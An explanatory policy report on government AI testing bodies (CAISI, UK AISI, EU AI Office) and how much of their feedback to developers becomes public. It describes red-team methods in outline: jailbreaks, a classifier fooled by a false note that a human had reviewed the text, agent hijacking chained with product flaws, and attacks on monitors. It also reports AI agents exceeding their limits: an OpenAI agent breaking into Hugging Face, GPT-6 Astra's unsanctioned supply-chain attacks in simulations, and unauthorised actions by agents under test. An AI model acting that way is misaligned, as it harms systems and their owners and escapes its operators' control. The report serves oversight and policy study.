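# Should government feedback to AI developers be made public, and what would transparency require?

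## What government feedback to AI developers consists of

Government feedback to AI developers is anything an official body tells a company that builds and releases AI models about those models or the company's conduct. It includes test scores, published criteria, advice on closing a security hole, and phone calls in which officials ask the company to hold back a release. Public bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union all give such feedback, and much of it is shared only with the company.

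The question arises because officials now know things about widely used AI models that users, buyers and legislators do not. By May 2026 the US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of advanced models, some of them still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In 2025, American officials found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product already on sale that operates a computer on its user's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take over the computer systems the agent was working with and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them and disclosed them itself in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Few people would want officials to announce such flaws before the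 company has fixed them, but it is harder to settle what the public should learn afterwards, and from whom.

### The bodies and their powers

The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most accounts of its work use. By November 2026 it was called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page that lists its tasks. These include writing guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, chiefly of cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. Nothing on the list gives CAISI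 the power to order a fix or stop a release.

US security agencies support CAISI's work through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members include experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service. The taskforce drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Evaluators from these agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and comment on them, so the feedback a developer gets from CAISI may include the views of several agencies.

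Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has tested models since the government founded it in November 2023. It too depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this. In November 2026, a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of safety differ. If UK AISI judges a safeguard too weak and the company disagrees, the company can release the model anyway, and outsiders will learn of the disagreement only if someone chooses to tell them.

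The European Union is the exception among the three because it can compel developers to act. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, seek access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But the office still does much of its work through conversation. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which sets out these powers, the Commission says it still prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps the powers for cases where talking fails. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the period before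 August as "very cooperative" and reports that the office used the mildest of its powers on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information.

### The US agreements

The United States government tests models before release under agreements with individual companies. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came in August 2024. Each gave the government access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* also announced a plan to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute.

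On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and other research, and they allow testing in classified settings. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and were meant to drive "voluntary product improvements". A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

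Some exchanges under these agreements are closer to joint research than to inspection. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop testing frameworks, datasets and workflows with NIST, alongside tests of Microsoft's own models. When the company helps build the test, it is hard to tell which part of the correspondence is the government's feedback.

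### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts when the developer gives the testers access to the model, often in several versions, so they can measure both what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are whatever stops a released model from helping with harmful requests. They include training that makes the model refuse, separate programs called classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and bans on abusive accounts. Testers want the safeguards switched off when they measure the model's abilities, since a refusal would hide what it can do. To test the safeguards, they want them switched on so they can look for a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a request that gets past them.

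Anthropic gave government testers models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so that they could build an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer. It also gave them design documents, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI let UK AISI read the written-out reasoning of its internal monitoring models and turned off the system that bans accounts. OpenAI observed that this help let the testers find failures that would be much harder for a malicious user without the same access to reach. A list of the findings that didn't mention this access would make the product look weaker against an ordinary attacker than it is.

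After the testers report back, the developer changes something and the testers try again. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle many times, meeting about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its government testers at critical moments. So there may be no single feedback document, only reports, calls, special configurations built for the next test, and later results that supersede earlier ones.

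A finding can also change during testing, so publishing it early risks publishing a mistake. CAISI at first thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. It later found that it could bypass those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an outsider plants instructions that the agent follows. The combined attack worked about half the time.

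All of this detail comes from the tested companies, which chose the examples. When their two accounts appeared in September 2025, UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to them, as did NIST. Even UK AISI's verdict that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post, in OpenAI's words.

### Five kinds of feedback

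**General rules and criteria** show every developer at once what officials look for. In late 2026, CAISI was inviting public comment until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. NIST lists the draft among its recent work, and anyone could read it and object to it.

**Decisions about coverage** determine whether a rule applies to a particular model. The main American example is the voluntary framework, an unpublished arrangement for reviewing models before release that stems from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The director of the NSA decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the framework. If it does, according to a policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, officials ask the developer for up to 30 days' access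 before the model goes even to "trusted partners", the organisations cleared to use it early. The decision can delay the model by a month even if it mentions no fault.

**Test results** record what a model did. In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the simulated network had no defenders. It also notes that the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models, so the American scores show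 what those models could do without those safeguards, not what a customer could get from them. According to the trade association techUK (2024), UK AISI meant its evaluations as early warnings and did not intend to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

**Recommended fixes** address faults that testers have found, though they often only describe the fault and leave the repair to the developer. For example, government testers discovered that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed some text could get it past one of Anthropic's early classifiers, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, which led the company to redesign the safeguard instead of patching it. Recommended fixes are the most sensitive kind of feedback to publish because attackers can use the description of a fault to exploit it until the developer acts.

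**Requests and orders about release** concern who gets a model, and when. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may formally "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses may be fined. Informal requests can also work. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who draw on press reports, write that the request interrupted UK AISI's access, which was restored after 17 days.

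### Three meanings of "public"

A call to make feedback public can refer to the rules, the results or the exchanges. The rules are the criteria and procedures that officials apply. The results are what officials conclude about a given model. The exchanges are what officials and the developer write or say to each other before that conclusion, including drafts and objections. A hospital choosing a model might be content with the results. A rival developer who suspects favouritism would want the exchanges, or at least the rules.

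| Kind of feedback | If the rules are public | If the results are public | If the exchanges are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules and criteria | The criteria, and who sets them | Reports on how officials have applied them | Developers' comments on drafts, and officials' replies |
| Decisions about coverage | The threshold a model must cross | Which models crossed it | The developer's arguments and the officials' reasons |
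| Test results | What the testers measure, and how they score it | The scores, with the conditions of the test | The full report to the developer, and any dispute over it |
| Recommended fixes | How long a developer has, and what counts as fixed | That a fault existed, and whether the developer fixed it | The vulnerability reports and the messages about them |
| Requests and orders about release | Who may ask, and on what grounds | That officials asked, and what the developer did | The letters, and notes of calls and meetings |

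Any one of the three can exist without the others. The Kimi K3 scores are public, though some of the benchmarks behind the assessment are private. The draft on uplift shows how officials think testers should measure a risk but doesn't report how any particular model did. OpenAI's account of its work with the two institutes is somewhere between results and exchanges, since it describes some of the reports and meetings without reproducing them. A developer can also include official results in its system card, the report it publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, in which case the developer chooses the wording.

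## How much the United States publishes

The US government has published only a small part of what it has learned from testing AI models. From late 2024 it released detailed reports on a few of them. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop, and two months later the White House finished a framework for reviewing new models but kept it private. CAISI has nevertheless continued to publish reports about Chinese models.

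### The reports up to mid-2026

The first reports, published jointly by the US and British institutes in late 2024, evaluated two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes had tested both before release, and the reports gave their scores on cyber, biological and software-development tasks. NIST still lists joint testing from that period among the centre's releases, but every later assessment it lists of a particular model is of a Chinese one.

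CAISI published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. That November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

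A full report includes methods as well as scores. The 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. CAISI (2026) says it used both its own tests and results the developer had reported, and includes appendices on the benchmarks, test set-up and statistics. CAISI adapts item response theory, a way of scoring exams that allows for how hard each question is, to combine many tests into one score. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%.

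The joint American and British report on Kimi K3 gives more detail about attacks. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The text of the report doesn't name those models, or the four closed models already on the market that had completed the simulated attack on a company network. The best two of those four succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The report therefore describes one Chinese model in detail but gives only a rough idea of what the American ones can do.

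CAISI published little even before any order to stop. By early May 2026, it had done more than 40 evaluations but released reports on only a handful of models. Its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are easier to write about, probably because anyone can download and run them, so CAISI usually needs no agreement with the developer and has few of the developer's secrets to protect.

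CAISI removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies after NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, according to press reports cited by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires secrecy only for a "classified benchmarking process" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Agencies must develop this process to assess AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer that receives a classified assessment presumably couldn't publish it in its system card.

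The order doesn't classify the voluntary framework, which it directs agencies to design with developers. Under the framework, a company could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government early access to it, and help officials choose the trusted partners. Government access must come with suitable terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. In context, those terms chiefly protect the developer, whose unreleased model officials would be using. The order leaves open whether a company may publicly repeat what officials tell it about that model.

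Officials can't use the order to forbid a release. One clause rules out reading the section to authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, so feedback under the framework is formally advice.

The order also changed which agencies run the testing. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, set up the classified process. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role. The lead agencies are much less used to publishing test reports on AI models. But the order doesn't mention CAISI or its reports, and the halt to those reports came from a separate instruction. The classified process also concerns cyber capabilities, not the biological and chemical risks that CAISI also tests for.

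### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews. The pause was to last while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Journal*'s account.

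The reported reason for the instruction was growing worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to a limited group of organisations looking for security flaws. Anonymous sources gave this reason, and a White House spokeswoman didn't confirm it, telling the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials had a different concern, that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

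Despite the pause, CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, five weeks after the *Journal*'s story. NIST said the model seemed potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but warned that people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. The Kimi K3 report followed six days later. On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, quote its finding that the model was the most cyber-capable of the open-weight models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

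The centre has kept publishing guidance. In October it issued advice on incidents during AI training and testing. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the centre's draft on measuring uplift for comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the executive branch now uses for AI under a presidential order, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains. The centre's name changed for the same reason.

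CAISI no longer seems to publish findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites a press report that CAISI had dropped such findings from its latest evaluations. The stated scope of the GLM-5.2 report, which lists capabilities, security and safeguards, is consistent with that account. Dropping the findings would be an odd security measure, since knowing that a chatbot repeats propaganda would not help anyone build a weapon.

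The halt's effect on American models is harder to judge, because CAISI had published no assessment devoted to one since 2024. The published record is consistent with three explanations: the pause covered only closed American models, officials have lifted it for Chinese models, or they now clear reports one at a time.

### The voluntary framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. In early August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official telling Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Policymakers and other observers had expected to see details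 because the order classified the benchmarking but not the framework.

The next day, White House staff took invited companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, through the text. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so even these companies have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Companies that weren't invited still didn't know what it said, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported. The same story raised the question of whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond.

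Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. These people described the main terms to Axios for the report on incidents and for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, according to Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a threshold set through a classified process | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
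| How long can officials examine a model? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | 30 days, preferably with a model close to its public version |
| Who reviews it? | The NSA director decides on coverage after consulting other officials | Officials from several agencies |
| How do officials protect the model? | Suitable confidentiality and security terms | Secure storage, limited staff access and detailed access logs |
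| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and the government select them together | Unclear |
| Must companies report incidents publicly? | No provision | No process |

The vague definition matters most to a company whose model is close to the threshold. One of Axios' sources described the government's message to developers as "you know what I mean". The order lets a developer ask officials whether its model is covered, but the developer can't check their answer against a published standard. Sources said companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, but those companies can't be sure without seeing the text.

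The framework does not cover open models, and it says that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. This is consistent with what CAISI still publishes. The Chinese models it has assessed since June were open-weight or about to become so. Closed American models go through the private review, and CAISI has published no report devoted to any of them since June.

The preference for near-final models means that officials test something close to what customers will use, but it leaves the developer less time to act on what they find. An earlier draft of the order had a review period of 90 days. With only 30 days, the tests could end before the two sides agree about a fault. The Brennan Center observes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might fear retaliation after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access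 to two models. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers could decline to take part, or that 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

That summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The break-in drew attention to a gap in the framework, which Axios' sources said had no procedure for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. No federal law supplied a procedure either, because Congress hadn't defined an incident or said who should investigate one.

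In October the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices covering such cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits or security measures. Near misses are a separate category. The last two practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The agencies marked the document as free for anyone to pass on. Developers therefore have a public statement of what officials would like them to disclose, but the document does not call on the agencies to disclose what they told a developer before or after an incident.

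The framework itself stayed private. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

### Congress and the centre's independence

The first objection from Congress came from Budd (2026), a senator from the president's own Republican Party, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the reported halt. He supported the NSA's part in testing and accepted that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, but he asked the administration to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. That example supports publishing reports on foreign models, which CAISI soon resumed. It gives less support for publishing officials' findings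 on American companies.

Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August with more pointed questions. He asked what had justified blocking the reports, removing the documentation on testing agreements and ousting two CAISI directors in succession. One served for four days in April. The other, according to the letter, resigned in July after three months, although the letter also cites reporting that the White House forced him out. Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and disinformation. He set a deadline of 1 September.

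In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the renamed centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The AP didn't name the office in the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also reported that the centre still had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was filling in. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

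Who the centre reports to affects who can hold back or change its findings. Some critics told the AP that the White House might soften or suppress results to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. The AP gave no example of an altered finding, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions about the centre. The AP also wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad given the July and September assessments and the guidance that followed.

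Congress has had trouble getting documents from the Commerce Department on other matters too. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that in nearly two years the department hadn't produced a single record in response to her oversight requests or formally replied to any of them. She set a deadline of 6 November (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention CAISI or the halt to its reports.

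Khanna and Lofgren wrote as members of the minority, who can ask for documents but can't issue subpoenas on their own. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and the committees they lead will then be able to subpoena the June instruction, the framework and the unpublished evaluations. A committee that obtains them could still agree to keep them confidential.

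## What Britain, the European Union, US states and developers disclose

Britain now publishes more about individual American AI models than the US government does. CAISI has not issued a report devoted to a single American model since 2024, while UK AISI published findings on at least three in 2026. Laws in the European Union, California and New York instead require developers to publish some safety information and send additional information to officials, who must keep much of it confidential.

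These laws mostly cover what companies tell governments. The public usually sees government feedback to a developer only if officials or the developer chooses to release it.

| Channel | What reaches the public | What stays private | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Selected test results, research and reports on its own incidents | Details of its test methods and most reports of flaws | UK AISI, which holds back proprietary and security information |
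| EU AI Office | Developers' summaries of their safety plans and risk assessments | The full versions, incident reports and most correspondence | Developers write the summaries, and the AI Act binds officials to confidentiality |
| California | Developers' safety plans and reports on new models, then yearly totals of incidents | Individual incident reports and assessments of models used inside the company | The legislature set the categories, and developers make the redactions |
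| New York, from 2027 | Developers' safety plans and a state office's annual reports | Material that fits an exception to the state's records law | The legislature, the new office and developers |
| Developers | System cards and blog posts | Whatever they leave out, unless a law requires it | Each developer |

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI set out its disclosure policy in February 2024, three months after it opened. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate the tests. The policy's wording lets the institute decide case by case which results to release.

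In the same statement, UK AISI says it does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate and takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model. A company that advertised a good result as government approval would be misusing the feedback.

In practice UK AISI has become more open about which models it tests. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. By that November it was naming them, and the list of updates kept by the AI Security Institute now includes alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 when the testers had it. (Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend.)

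The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a good example of what the institute releases. It describes two kinds of test of the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In one kind, capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

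The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, like the one in the later report on Kimi K3. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

UK AISI attaches caveats to these results. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process,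 which suggests that a better-funded attacker might get more out of it.

The report describes what the model could do and ends by advising organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control who has access and keep thorough logs. It doesn't discuss how well the model's safeguards held up or include any recommendations from UK AISI to Anthropic.

That gap is probably large. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of UK AISI's parent department, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The public has descriptions of only some of them, mostly from the companies. This fits the process that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which is to test systems with developers, find the vulnerabilities and fix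 them before wide use. That process doesn't require keeping vulnerabilities secret after they are fixed.

Sometimes the institute publishes the general lesson and leaves out the individual case. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations to show how fast AI abilities were growing. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. It has also publicised attacks on safeguards. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses the institute's own failures, which involved unauthorised actions by agents it was testing.

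UK AISI's most pointed publication about an American product, released on 28 September 2026, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software or a service that the real target depends on. OpenAI had already released the model, so the finding came too late to inform the launch, but customers could use it to decide how much freedom to give the model. CAISI seems unlikely to publish something similar at the moment. Even the joint report on Kimi K3 in July 2026 left the strongest American models unnamed, although UK AISI had published Mythos Preview's scores under its own name three months earlier.

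### The request to test in America first

UK AISI can publish findings on American models only if it can test them, and in September 2026 its early access began to look less secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift, and Anthropic gave no public explanation.

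At that point the problem seemed to involve one company. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* carried a Cabinet Office spokesperson's reply that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

Then, on 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which relays *Politico*'s account, says the request came from the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. UK AISI could presumably still use the public versions, but it had lost early access, and perhaps also the versions with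 safeguards removed that make its tests informative.

The public heard two reasons for the request. A senior US official told *Politico* that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A security rule would give Britain access once American defenders had patched their systems, while a rule based on nationality would have no obvious end.

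The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is also hard to check. If the policy was in place at the start of September, it might explain why UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in September or just before. American agencies may have finished with Astra first, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly. A published request with a date and a list of models would show when the policy began and which models it covered.

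On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* stories, so the request itself may have lasted longer.

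The request and its withdrawal are both consequential government feedback, and the public learned of them from newspapers. As far as the press accounts show, neither company had published the request before *Politico* reported it.

### What the European Union keeps confidential

The EU depends less on developers' goodwill, but its law strictly limits what officials can reveal. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect interests including trade secrets and source code, inspections and audits, national security, and criminal or administrative proceedings. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

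Article 78 protects trade secrets, but with the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which cover, for example, someone who reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. People can also request documents under EU law on access to documents, though that law has its own exceptions. But an official needs a reason that overcomes Article 78 to publish a developer's test results, and can usually rely on Article 78 alone to keep them private.

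Most of what the AI Office receives about the riskiest models comes through the Code of Practice, a set of commitments published in July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

That chapter creates two versions of the same information. A developer writes a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce severe risks, and then a Model Report for each model the chapter covers. The report includes the developer's evaluations, safeguards and reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets both documents without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The Model Report is normally due by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim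 version and take up to 15 more business days.

Developers have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce a severe risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a Model Report should still outline the risk assessment and the safeguards. A developer doesn't have to publish this summary if it can show that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer.

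Under the Code, the AI Office can also receive some government feedback from outside the EU. Developers must give the office available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If UK AISI acted as such an evaluator and agreed to share its report on a model, the AI Office could read the report while the public saw a sentence or two about it.

Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office on a separate timetable. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to health or fundamental rights. They add detail to these initial reports as they learn more. The Code doesn't require them to publish the reports.

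The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Articles 91 to 93, which set out its main powers, don't require it to publish what it asked for, what it found or how the company answered. For now, lawyers who represent the developers are among the better public sources on how the Commission's AI Office behaves.

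Some European access is also still voluntary. In September, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web.

### What California and New York collect

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Third-party evaluators probably include government testers, so a developer might have to mention CAISI's involvement, but the law doesn't require it to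 reproduce CAISI's findings.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements are useful in a disclosure rule because readers can at least see that something is missing, and investigators can later check whether the developer redacted honestly.

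Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and tell the office about in writing. SB 53 exempts the incident reports, these summaries and certain reports from employees who raise safety concerns from California's public-records law.

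To make up for that, the office must produce an annual report from 1 January 2027 with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the legislature and the governor, and the exemption for individual incident reports doesn't cover it. Only a few companies are large enough to fall under the law, and a detailed description of an incident could identify the company involved, so the office may publish little more than totals.

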